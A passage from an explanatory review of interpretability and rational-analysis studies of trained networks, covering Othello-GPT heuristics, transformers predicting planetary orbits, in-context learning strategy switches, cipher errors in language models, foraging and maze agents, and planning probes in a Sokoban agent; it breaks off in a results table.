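Singh and colleagues automated the search. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board with at most four questions on any path. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees barely affected the network's accuracy.

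They then tested the rules by ablating, for each square, the neurons that seemed to detect one pattern. They compared the effect in positions where that pattern applied with the effect in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the targeted cases and 8 percent of the comparison cases. The neurons clearly matter for the patterns they detect, but the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in the other 66 percent of targeted cases. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms contribute.

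*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which grew out of a bachelor's thesis, found evidence against simple neuron rules for flipping discs. The project identified neurons that respond when a particular line of discs must flip. For each move, it left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged and replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages. In the early layers, this worked no better than averaging every neuron's activation. The write-up calls the evidence mild because the experiment covered only one family of rules and might have contained a bug.

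The same project found that attention heads carry each disc's colour forward from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this process agreed with the real attention layers on 82 percent of occupied squares. Agreement varied a lot by layer, stage of the game and whether the square was on the edge of the board, and different heads handled different regions. The write-up presents the simplified version as only a rough approximation.

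### When many local rules amount to an algorithm

Some readers of the 2024 work replied that a bag of rules may be close to the best this type of network can do. A person following a game updates the board after each move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has just eight layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed about previous moves. It can't finish computing the board after move 39 before it starts on move 40, so it has to work with provisional estimates.

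Another reply concerns the word "heuristic". A computer chip can add two numbers quickly by making many simple checks on their digits in parallel. Inspected one by one, the checks might look like unrelated rules, but together they carry out addition exactly. On this view, a set of rules should be judged by whether a short description generates all of them.

For Othello, the answer differs between the two halves of the task. All 1,036 patterns that make moves legal follow from a one-sentence rule about trapped lines, so a network that detected every pattern on a correct board would be running an exact algorithm in parallel. The rule about A4 is a heuristic in the stricter sense, because it doesn't account for who owns the discs and is wrong on some boards.

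What researchers find also depends on their tools. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types themselves, and that a model reading numbers digit by digit might give different results. Singh and colleagues' trees can't capture a rule with five conditions, and their method assumes that single neurons are the right units to study. The finding that simple probes can read the Othello board depended on describing the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A researcher who searches for short rules in single neurons will find some if they exist, but may miss a procedure spread across thousands of neurons.

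Ablation experiments reduce this problem, because a badly chosen description should fail to predict which inputs the network handles worse after the ablation. But a description can predict the damage well and still cover only part of the mechanism. The evidence so far better supports the claim that these networks contain many heuristics than the claim that they contain nothing else.

### Orbits without a law of force

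Researchers can also test what a network has learned without choosing which internal units to study. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave trained networks a small amount of further training on a new task and observed how they generalised. For example, a network might be trained on the movements of an agent that starts at the first of five positions in a line. The sequences "right" and "right, left, right" both end at the second position. If the network has learned to track position, it should give both sequences the same label after researchers teach it arbitrary labels for a few positions.

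When they applied this test to Othello, with boards in place of positions, pre-training a transformer on the game didn't help. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and one without that pre-training scored 0.71.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks they tested tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When they trained a network of another design to output the full board, it often output a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one. This is the clearest case in which a measured regularity helps explain what a network learned. Predicting legal moves requires only the features of the board that affect legality, and the networks generalised partly according to those features.

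This is consistent with the probes' accuracy of over 99 percent at reading the board, because that figure is for single squares. If a probe got each of the 64 squares right 99 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right only 53 percent of the time. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use when it learns something new.

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, leaving out the planets' small pull on one another. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

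They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The predictions were poor. To summarise them, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

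This comparison is partly unfair to the transformer, because positions alone give very little information about a planet's mass. A planet ten times heavier than another on the same orbit is pulled with ten times the force but follows almost the same path. This can't explain the whole failure, though, because the positions do reveal the distance to the sun, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

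Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which may overstate how much structure it has. Symbolic regression returns a formula even for predictions that follow no law, and formulas such as the cosine of a cosine of a mass look like attempts to fit noise. The experiment is good evidence that the network had no stable representation of force that it could use in the new task, but it doesn't show which rules the network used to predict the orbits so well.

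### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked what would have to change for a transformer to learn about forces. They first looked at how Vafa and colleagues' network represented space. Training starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86, and a network can't calculate distances accurately from coordinates this imprecise.

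Using fewer bins helped. In small experiments on simple waves, the error of the map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 · *D*^−1.15 · *V*^1.33,

where *D* is the amount of training data and *V* is the number of bins. Halving the number of bins cut the error by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data cut it by about 2.2. Another solution is to give the network the coordinates themselves, without bins. Small errors then build up from one predicted position to the next, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with errors. With the right amount of noise, networks using plain coordinates beat those using bins at every amount of training data they tried.

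Even then, networks that could see many past positions didn't learn Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse (*R*² of about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). With a context of only two positions, they recovered the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

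Two positions are enough because of how motion under a force works. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δ*t*².

Liu and colleagues used units in which the acceleration towards the sun is 1/*r*², and a time step of 0.2. In one step, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull reduces the first coordinate by 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network given only the first two positions has to account for the pull, whereas one given 100 positions can work out the ellipse and continue it.

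The Keplerian networks also predicted better, because an estimate based on many points is less sensitive to noise. In both teams' data, every planet follows an ellipse undisturbed by other planets, so fitting ellipses suits the training environment, and failing to learn about forces isn't a sign of failed training. If the planets pulled strongly on one another, ellipses would fit less well and forces should become more useful. Training networks on such systems would test whether the environment determines which method they learn.

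However, the context length is a property of the network. The solar systems were the same in both cases, and limiting the network's input changed the solution it learned. This fits rational analysis better than an account based on the environment alone, since the best response depends on the available information and computation as well as on the data. But the evidence about what the networks represent comes from linear probes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. Their suggestion that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations remains speculation.

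The Keplerian and Newtonian networks represent different things, and their context length predicts this difference. A goal of predicting planetary motion accurately wouldn't distinguish them, because both networks have the same training objective and so would have the same goal.

A network trained to predict can still plan in some circumstances. When a language model writes, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it could choose a word for its effect on later words. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, plans ahead to a limited extent, within a single line of text. Commercial models are also trained further after learning to predict text, so the planning may not come from prediction alone. The experiments on arithmetic, Othello and orbits found no similar planning, and those tasks don't require it, because the correct prediction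 doesn't depend on what the network will output next.

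## Predicting a network's strategy from its training environment

It is harder to predict, from the training data alone, which strategy a network will learn and when it will switch to another than to find a regularity in the data that fits a strategy already described. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, attempted such predictions for small transformers using Anderson's rational analysis. They took the training objective as the goal and the training data as the environment, and added two assumptions about the limits of neural networks.

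The researchers wanted to predict in-context learning, where a network with frozen weights uses the earlier items in its input to predict later ones. A network can nearly always get a lower training loss by memorising its training tasks. Yet in earlier experiments, transformers often first learned a strategy that also worked on new tasks, then lost it if training continued.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

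Each experiment starts by drawing *D* tasks at random from a wide distribution and fixing them for the whole of training. Wurgaft and colleagues varied *D* from 4 to 4,096 in three settings:

- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mixture of ball types. The network sees a series of balls from one urn and predicts the next.
- **Regression.** Each task is a list of weights **w**. The network sees inputs **x** with noisy outputs *y* = **w**·**x** + noise, and predicts the output for a new input.
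- **Classification.** Each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees noisy copies of labelled items, then another noisy copy of one of them, and predicts its label.

They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the data come from one of the *D* training tasks:

M(next | so far) = sum over training tasks *d* of P(*d* | so far) × P(next | *d*).

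The generalising predictor, G, replaces this sum with an average over every task in the wide distribution. M is the best possible predictor for the training tasks, and G is the best possible for new tasks from the same distribution.

For the urns, G's probability that the next ball is type *k* is (*n*ₖ + 1)/(*n* + *m*), where *n*ₖ is the number of balls of that type drawn so far, *n* is the total number drawn and *m* is the number of types. M weights each training urn in proportion to the probability that it would produce the balls drawn so far, then takes the weighted average of the urns' mixtures.

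Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, A with 80 percent red balls and B with 20 percent. Each red ball favours A by four to one, and each blue ball favours B by four to one. After three red balls and two blue, the odds are four to one for A. Under M, the chance that the next ball is red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while under G it is 4/7, or 0.57.

| Balls so far | M: chance of red next | G: chance of red next |
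|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 2 blue | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 8 red, 2 blue | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 52 red, 48 blue | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The second row is typical of urn A, and M is exactly right about it. The third row probably comes from a new urn with equal numbers of each colour. M is badly wrong about this row because it allows only for urns A and B, and four extra red balls make A 256 times as likely as B.

In regression, G is ridge regression, which estimates the weights as **ŵ** = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*, where *X* holds the inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise. M averages the stored weight lists, with each list counting in proportion to exp(−squared error/2σ²). If the training tasks were lines with slopes of 2 and −1 and the new data clearly had a slope of 1.2, G would estimate a slope of about 1.2 and M about 2. In classification, M compares the final item with all the stored items and ignores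 the context. G compares it with the items in the context and copies the label of the closest matches.

### Evidence against complexity

To see which predictor a trained network *h* resembled, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance *d* between their predictions and calculated

relative distance = ½ × (1 + (*d*(*h*, G) − *d*(*h*, M)) / *d*(G, M)).

The score is 0 if the network matches G and 1 if it matches M. Suppose a network puts the chance of red at 0.65 after three red balls and two blue. If distance is the difference between probabilities, the score is 0.72, so the network is closer to M. The researchers used standard measures of distance and averaged over many sequences.

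In all three settings, networks with few training tasks soon behaved like M. With an intermediate number, they first behaved like G and later like M. With many tasks, they often still behaved like G when training ended after 100,000 steps.

To predict these changes, Wurgaft and colleagues treated training as a Bayesian learner's choice between M and G. They assumed that simpler predictors start with a higher probability, and that a network learns less from each additional example as training goes on. After *N* training steps, the log odds in favour of M are

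η = γ · *N*^(1−α) · Δ*L* − ln 2 · (*K*(M)^β − *K*(G)^β).

Here Δ*L* is how much lower M's loss is than G's on the training tasks, and *K* is a predictor's complexity. The exponent 1 − α comes from the observation that a network's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training. The parameters α, β and γ are fitted to the networks' behaviour. The predicted output is a blend of the two predictors' outputs, and M's share is 1/(1 + *e*^(−η)).

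Nobody can compute a program's true complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the same thing, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code together with any data it needed. M needs a table of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with *D*, whereas G needs no such table.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ · Δ*L* is 0.1 and the complexity term is 10. After 2,500 steps, the evidence term is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so η is −5 and M's share is under 1 percent. After 10,000 steps, the two terms are equal, each predictor has a half share, and the blend for three red balls and two blue is 0.63. After 22,500 steps, M's share is over 99 percent. The network therefore generalises at first because the general rule is simpler, and stops when the evidence for the more complex rule outweighs its added complexity.

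Data compression involves the same trade-off. Suppose someone sends a record of all the balls drawn in training. They could start with a table of the urns, which would let them encode each sequence in fewer bits. If the table takes 20,000 bits and saves 2 bits per sequence, it shortens the total message when there are more than 10,000 sequences. The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule that gives the shortest total message. The formula reduces to this principle if α is 0, β and γ are 1, and Δ*L* is the saving per sequence. Real networks depart from this ideal. Without α, the formula predicts that they memorise much too quickly, and without β, it penalises complexity too heavily.

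This account assumes that networks favour simple solutions but doesn't explain why they do. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Eric Elmoznino and colleagues, which suggests that training a network to predict the next item in a sequence itself minimises both loss and complexity.

### How good are the predictions?

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of setting, network width, input length and task size, each with 11 training runs. They fitted α, β and γ on 80 percent of the conditions and held out the rest. An earlier method that fitted the blend separately in every condition would have needed over 900 parameters for many of these combinations.

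The formula predicted the regression networks' outputs with an average *R*² of 0.97. For urns the average rank correlation was 0.97, and for classification the average agreement was 0.92. The predicted share of M also correlated at 0.98 or higher with the measured relative distance in every setting, although the researchers hadn't fitted the formula to that measure. The averages include the conditions used for fitting, so they partly measure fit rather than prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the formula also worked well on held-out conditions, but these came from the same range of *D* and *N* as the others.

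Forecasting when a network will switch from G to M is a harder test. Setting η to zero gives the switching time

*N*\* = (complexity term / (γ · Δ*L*))^(1/(1−α)).

In the example with a switch at 10,000 steps, doubling the complexity term would delay it to 40,000 steps. Adding tasks also tends to bring the predictions of M and G closer together, because the training urns cover more of the possible mixtures. If this also halved Δ*L*, the switch would come at 160,000 steps. Under the formula, the switching time therefore grows faster than the number of tasks, and the switch may effectively never happen if the two predictors are similar enough.

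The urn networks showed this faster-than-proportional growth. To observe late switches, the researchers trained one network with 256 urns for 2 million steps and one with 512 urns for 10 million. They also gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, because networks with a constant rate tended to stop short of full memorisation. The forecasts were accurate at first, but the last two switches came later than predicted. In regression, lengthening the initial warm-up of the learning rate from 500 to 5,000 steps stopped a network from following the predicted course, even though the environment was the same.

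The researchers also had to adjust the complexity measure by hand, multiplying the estimated size of G's code by five in three classification conditions because networks memorised small sets of items more readily than the formula predicted. They disclose this, and copying a label from the context may well be harder for a transformer than the short Python code for doing so suggests. But adjusting complexity after seeing the result invites the "just-so story" objection. Wider networks also memorised more, which the formula could match only with a lower β. A researcher who knows only the training data can therefore predict the general pattern but not the step at which a particular network will switch.

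The choice of candidate strategies matters too, because a relative distance can be computed for any network, even one that follows a third strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues also checked the absolute distances and left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor fitted. They acknowledge that they studied only settings where two predictors explain most of the behaviour.

### A race between circuits

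Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal mechanisms behind a similar switch. Reddy also worked on the 2025 study. They used sequences from *K* Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

This task has four candidate strategies instead of two. A network can count how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another. In the sequence ABABAB, the first count makes A and B equally likely to come next, while the second predicts A. The network can then predict directly from either count or use it to identify which training chain produced the sequence.

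Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each strategy. The best generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. The best memorising circuit averages information about pairs of neighbouring states into a summary, which a later layer uses to retrieve the probabilities of a stored chain. When the researchers patched the summary of a sequence from chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted as if it were reading chain B. This is strong evidence that the memorising strategy describes the network's computation as well as its behaviour.

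Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94, the networks memorised without first learning the better generalising strategy. Between about 94 and 7,000, they generalised and later memorised. Above about 7,000, the researchers expect a network to generalise indefinitely. They inferred this threshold from how steeply the delay before memorisation rose with the number of chains. A second estimate, based on the share of chains memorised, was about 5,000.

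The upper threshold broadly supports the trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising more chains requires more capacity, and in a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly found that wider networks memorise more. But their formula has no fixed limit on storage. It predicts an endless delay only if memorising no longer reduces the loss, whereas Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to what the network can store and retrieve.

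The lower threshold is harder to reconcile with the formula, because it depends on which circuit forms first. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the generalising circuit without changing the data or the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. They also trained 64 networks, each with different random starting weights, on the same 94 chains. Some soon formed the generalising circuit, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

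Wurgaft and colleagues' formula assumes that both strategies are available from the start. It predicts a single blend for each combination of data and training time, so it can't predict which of two identically trained networks will generalise. Gibson and colleagues' experiments show that near the threshold, the training data do not determine the strategy. However, they didn't test the formula, and its fitted parameters might account for some of these effects.

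### Simple rules or direct fit

In 2020, the neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein gave a different account of how networks fit their environment, which they called direct fit. They argued that networks with very many parameters need not learn simple rules behind their data. Given enough varied examples, a network can fit them directly and interpolate between them, much as evolution produces organisms that suit their surroundings without any model of why they do. Such a network does well where its training examples are dense and may fail elsewhere.

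With many training urns, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, because a table covering most possible mixtures gives nearly the same predictions as the general rule. They differ more when there are fewer tasks. A network trained on only 64 regression tasks uses the general rule first, even though it could do better by memorising them. The simplicity account predicts this early stage, but direct fit gives no obvious reason for it. The same network later memorises the tasks, and from then on its failures on new tasks are the kind direct fit predicts.

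M and G are each optimal under their own assumptions, so neither is a heuristic in the sense of ignoring available information. The closest case Wurgaft and colleagues discuss is a language-modelling experiment by Tian Qin and colleagues, in which the diversity and complexity of the data determined whether a network learned a bag of heuristics or the underlying grammar. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off might explain this result, but they haven't tested it.

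### Ciphers and probable sentences

Two years before the urn experiments, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to commercial language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Without a formula for the models' behaviour, they asked what difficulties to expect from a system trained mainly to predict the next word of Internet text. They predicted that its accuracy would depend on probability even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

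Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. Each letter has been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so only one answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, however, the answer that a good predictor of text should choose is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model could work out the first factor perfectly, the second wouldn't matter, because every wrong answer would have a probability of zero. But if its imperfect decoding favours the correct word by ten to one, and a wrong word is 50 times as common in that context, the model will favour the wrong word by five to one. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 replaced the unusual words with "Annabeth" and "Prophetic".

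They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. To vary the probability of a sentence, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words for the least probable set. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Probable case | Improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place shift cipher | answer | 51 percent | 13 percent |
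| Reverse a list of words | answer | 97 percent | 53 percent |
| Encode a 13-place shift cipher | input | 21 percent | 11 percent |
| Translate into Pig Latin | version of the task | 42 percent | 23 percent |

McCoy and colleagues had predicted that the answer's probability would matter more than the input's. The answer's probability has some influence whenever the model is uncertain about the answer, whereas a rare input matters only if the model needed experience with that particular input.

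They also checked how common some tasks were, which the studies of arithmetic and units had not done. The 13-place cipher, which people use online to hide spoilers, was about 60 times as common in Internet text as the 2-place cipher, and both models decoded it much better. The 13-place cipher may also be easier because shifting a letter 13 places gives the same result in either direction, so a model can't shift the wrong way. But shifting the wrong way doesn't explain errors such as decoding "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

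The environmental explanation predicts these differences, while "the model is trying to decode the message" predicts none of them. But people who guess words from context might also make more mistakes on scrambled sentences, so the pattern may not be unique to systems trained on next-word prediction.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible. They mostly asked for immediate answers, and they analysed only the first stage of training, not the later stage that teaches models to follow instructions. In 2024 the same team tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason in writing before answering. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the task or example was probable,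 and it needed less written reasoning in those cases. The size of the effects found in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to their size in newer models, which train much more on reasoning.

### Agents trained in different worlds

In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) ran a version of the retraining test described earlier for the grid mouse. They used groups of 100 agents that searched for good solutions to a puzzle. Each solution was a string of 15 binary digits whose payoff depended on how the digits combined. At each step, every agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three others and chose a new solution. All the agents used the same network, and each received its own payoff as reward.

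In the standard environment, the network began training by choosing at random, then copied the most common solution it saw, and then copied the best one. It eventually learned to copy the best neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise to search at random. This rule outperformed all 12 hand-written strategies that Ha and Jeong tried.

The network learned a general rule when each training round used a new puzzle, but it converged on a single solution when the researchers reused one puzzle or ten. This resembles the urn results, where a small set of tasks also favours memorisation.

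Ha and Jeong then compared networks trained in two other environments. In the first, the puzzle changed every 50 steps. In the second, it stayed the same for 400 steps and was smoother, meaning that similar solutions had more similar payoffs. Both networks learned roughly the same rule, but the first copied each digit of a better solution with a probability of 0.994 and the second with a probability of 0.927. If these rates apply independently to all 15 digits, the first network makes an exact copy 92 percent of the time and the second only 32 percent. Each was the best of the four networks in its own environment and did significantly worse in the other's.

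Faithful copying plausibly helps when there is little time before the puzzle changes, while copying errors help agents find new solutions when there is more time. The reward was the payoff in both environments, so an observer who knew only that the agents "want" a high payoff couldn't predict which network copies more faithfully. But Ha and Jeong compared only one network per environment, so they can't rule out that chance in training contributed to the difference.

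They describe the final rule as long-term cooperation, because an agent with a good solution gives it up to search at random, and others can then copy whatever it finds. They argue that this behaviour requires long-term planning, but reinforcement learning can credit an action with rewards that arrive many steps later, so it could produce this rule in a network that never looks ahead.

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) studied a problem for which biologists know the optimal solution. An animal gets less and less food as it depletes a patch, and has to decide when to travel to a fresh one. According to the marginal value theorem, it should leave when the patch's current yield falls below the average yield of the environment, including travel time. Suppose a berry patch yields 8, 6, 4 and 2 berries in successive minutes.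 If the next patch is two minutes away, leaving after three minutes gives the best average, at 18 berries every five minutes. If it is seven minutes away, staying for the fourth minute is slightly better.

Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents in a simulated world with two patches whose distance apart varied between episodes. On average, the agents stayed in a patch almost ten steps longer for each extra metre between the two. An agent that left at a fixed level of depletion, which it could tell from the patch's colour, wouldn't have adjusted to distance. But the agents also stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimum.

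In the theorem, a berry is worth the same now or later, but the training objective, like most in reinforcement learning, discounted later rewards. Suppose that in the berry example with a two-minute walk, a reward loses half its value for each minute of delay. Staying for the fourth minute then becomes the better choice, because the 2 berries are available immediately and the 8 in the next patch come only after the walk.

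Wispinski and colleagues trained groups of agents with four different discount rates, and those that discounted the future less stayed closer to the theorem's recommendation. They report that the agents came close to optimal behaviour when the calculation of what was optimal included discounting. This is a better reason to revise the assumed goal than a poor fit alone, because the researchers set the discount rates and could check that changing them changed the behaviour as expected. The result still doesn't show that the agents calculate average yields. Wispinski and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a simple mechanism that accumulates evidence comes close to the optimal leaving times.

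## Networks that act in mazes, puzzles and chess

Behaviour alone rarely reveals whether an agent plans or follows rules, as the foraging agents illustrate. Researchers have examined the internal workings of three other trained networks: one that moves a mouse through a maze, one that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and one that plays chess. The four tests described for the grid mouse (change the environment, block the usual route, retrain elsewhere, alter an internal state) apply to all three, although the researchers didn't run every test on every network.

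### The mouse in full-size mazes

The full-size cheese maze is a grid of up to 25 by 25 squares with random walls. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to move a mouse through such mazes. They placed the cheese within a region at the top right, whose size differed for each network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* focuses on the network trained with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. This network has 3.5 million weights and takes a small colour picture of the maze as input.

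These mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. When the cheese lies elsewhere, the routes to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first and then split at a square the researchers call the decision square. They ran the mouse in more than 5,000 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the usual region. It reached the cheese in 71 percent of them. In others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

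The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from the layout, using a statistical model with three inputs: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The model was right in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese", so it made a little over a third fewer errors.

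The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese predicted the mouse's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Suppose two pieces of cheese are each ten steps away, one just behind a wall and the other at the end of a long corridor. A planner that weighed reward against effort would treat them alike, but this mouse is more likely to go for the one behind the wall, as if it followed a rule to pursue cheese that looks near.

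The researchers examined the network's activations about halfway through to find out how it represents the cheese's location. There it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map with one number for each part of the maze. In 11 channels, high numbers marked the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels with the same channels from a run on another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

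Raising one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right. The researchers scored each target square by the average probability (a geometric mean) of the steps on the direct path to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, the scores averaged 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. A mouse that took each correct step with a probability of 0.7 would complete a ten-step path without straying only 3 percent of the time. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find.

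### One goal, two goals or a set of rules?

The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. Their case is strongest for the cheese being one of those goals. After an edit, the mouse often finds its way around the walls to a new place, which a habit of moving up and right couldn't produce.

The evidence that the corner is a second goal is weaker. The researchers compared the network's activations on a maze and on a copy that extended further up, and used the difference as a "top-right" signal. Adding this signal made moves towards the corner more likely, but subtracting it didn't make them less likely. Subtracting a similar signal for the cheese made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, and adding it had no effect. If the network stored the corner as a destination in the same way as the cheese, subtracting the top-right signal should have made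 moves towards the corner less likely. In one of the researchers' examples, the unedited network didn't take the mouse all the way to the corner.

Yet the mouse's pull towards the top right is more complex than the fixed rule on the small grid. That rule would get stuck in the first dead end, whereas the mouse can get most of the way to the corner through mazes it has never seen. This is only weak evidence that it plans its routes, because it trained on 100,000 layouts. Finding out whether it does would require tracing how the network's later layers turn a location into a route.

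The evidence best supports the view that the mouse has one goal, cheese, which it pursues mainly when the cheese looks near, and a pull towards the top right that could be a goal or a habit. This could be described as "context-dependent goals", but the statistical model's success doesn't favour that description over context-dependent rules, because rules triggered by distance would be just as predictable.

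### Changing how often the cheese moves

The mouse is presumably drawn to the corner because the cheese was always near that corner in its training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how many training mazes must have the cheese elsewhere to prevent this.

Suppose the cheese lies away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes, and a corner-seeking network never finds it there. That network gets an average reward of 0.99, while a cheese-seeking network gets 1. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, it could produce either network. The paper's first theorem generalises this example. Ordinary training can produce a network that pursues the wrong goal whenever the share of mazes in which that goal loses reward is no larger than the gap from the best possible average at which training stops.

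The proposed remedy is to choose training mazes by their regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and what the network earns there:

regret(π, maze) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, maze) − *V*(π, maze),

where *V* is the average reward of a policy. The corner-seeker has a regret of 0 in 99 percent of the mazes and 1 in the others. An adversary that always picked the mazes with the highest regret would train it only on those others, where it earns nothing. By the second theorem, a network whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best possible reward on any mix of mazes.

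The researchers usually put the cheese in the top-left corner and varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With mazes drawn at random, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10 percent. Methods that store and replay high-regret mazes solved the problem at 1 percent, and some did so at lower shares.

These thresholds depend on the task. Ordinary training needed only about 1 percent in a similar maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 percent was enough in CoinRun. One of the regret methods did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. It estimated the best possible reward from the highest reward the mouse had achieved, and the mouse rarely did well on the exceptions by chance.

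The reward stayed the same throughout, so this is a version of the retraining test, and the training distribution determined where the mouse went. The researchers kept the walls fixed and tried 122 cheese positions. The number of positions in which the mouse reached the cheese rose gradually as exceptions became more common or the training method improved. Partial rules or a mixture of pulls would explain this more easily than one goal replacing another. But the researchers measured only reward, and the change inside the network might be more abrupt.

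### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player often can't undo a mistake, unlike a mouse that takes a wrong turn in a maze, because boxes can't be pulled. One push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, so it has no built-in component for predicting what its actions will do. It has three layers with a memory in the shape of the board, and it runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick.

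Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to read from the network's memory the direction from which the agent will next enter each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. The predictions read from the network's memory formed connected paths on the board from boxes to targets. Some paths at first ran into an obstacle and then changed, which Bush and colleagues take as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans.

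To check that the agent uses these plans, they also edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's signal for "never" to the short route at every step. They also added the signal for the correct direction to the start of the long route until the agent had taken that first step. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with signals from probes with random weights.

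| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Random control | Agent pushes a box along the long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 percent | 33.7 percent | 56.2 percent | 31.5 percent |
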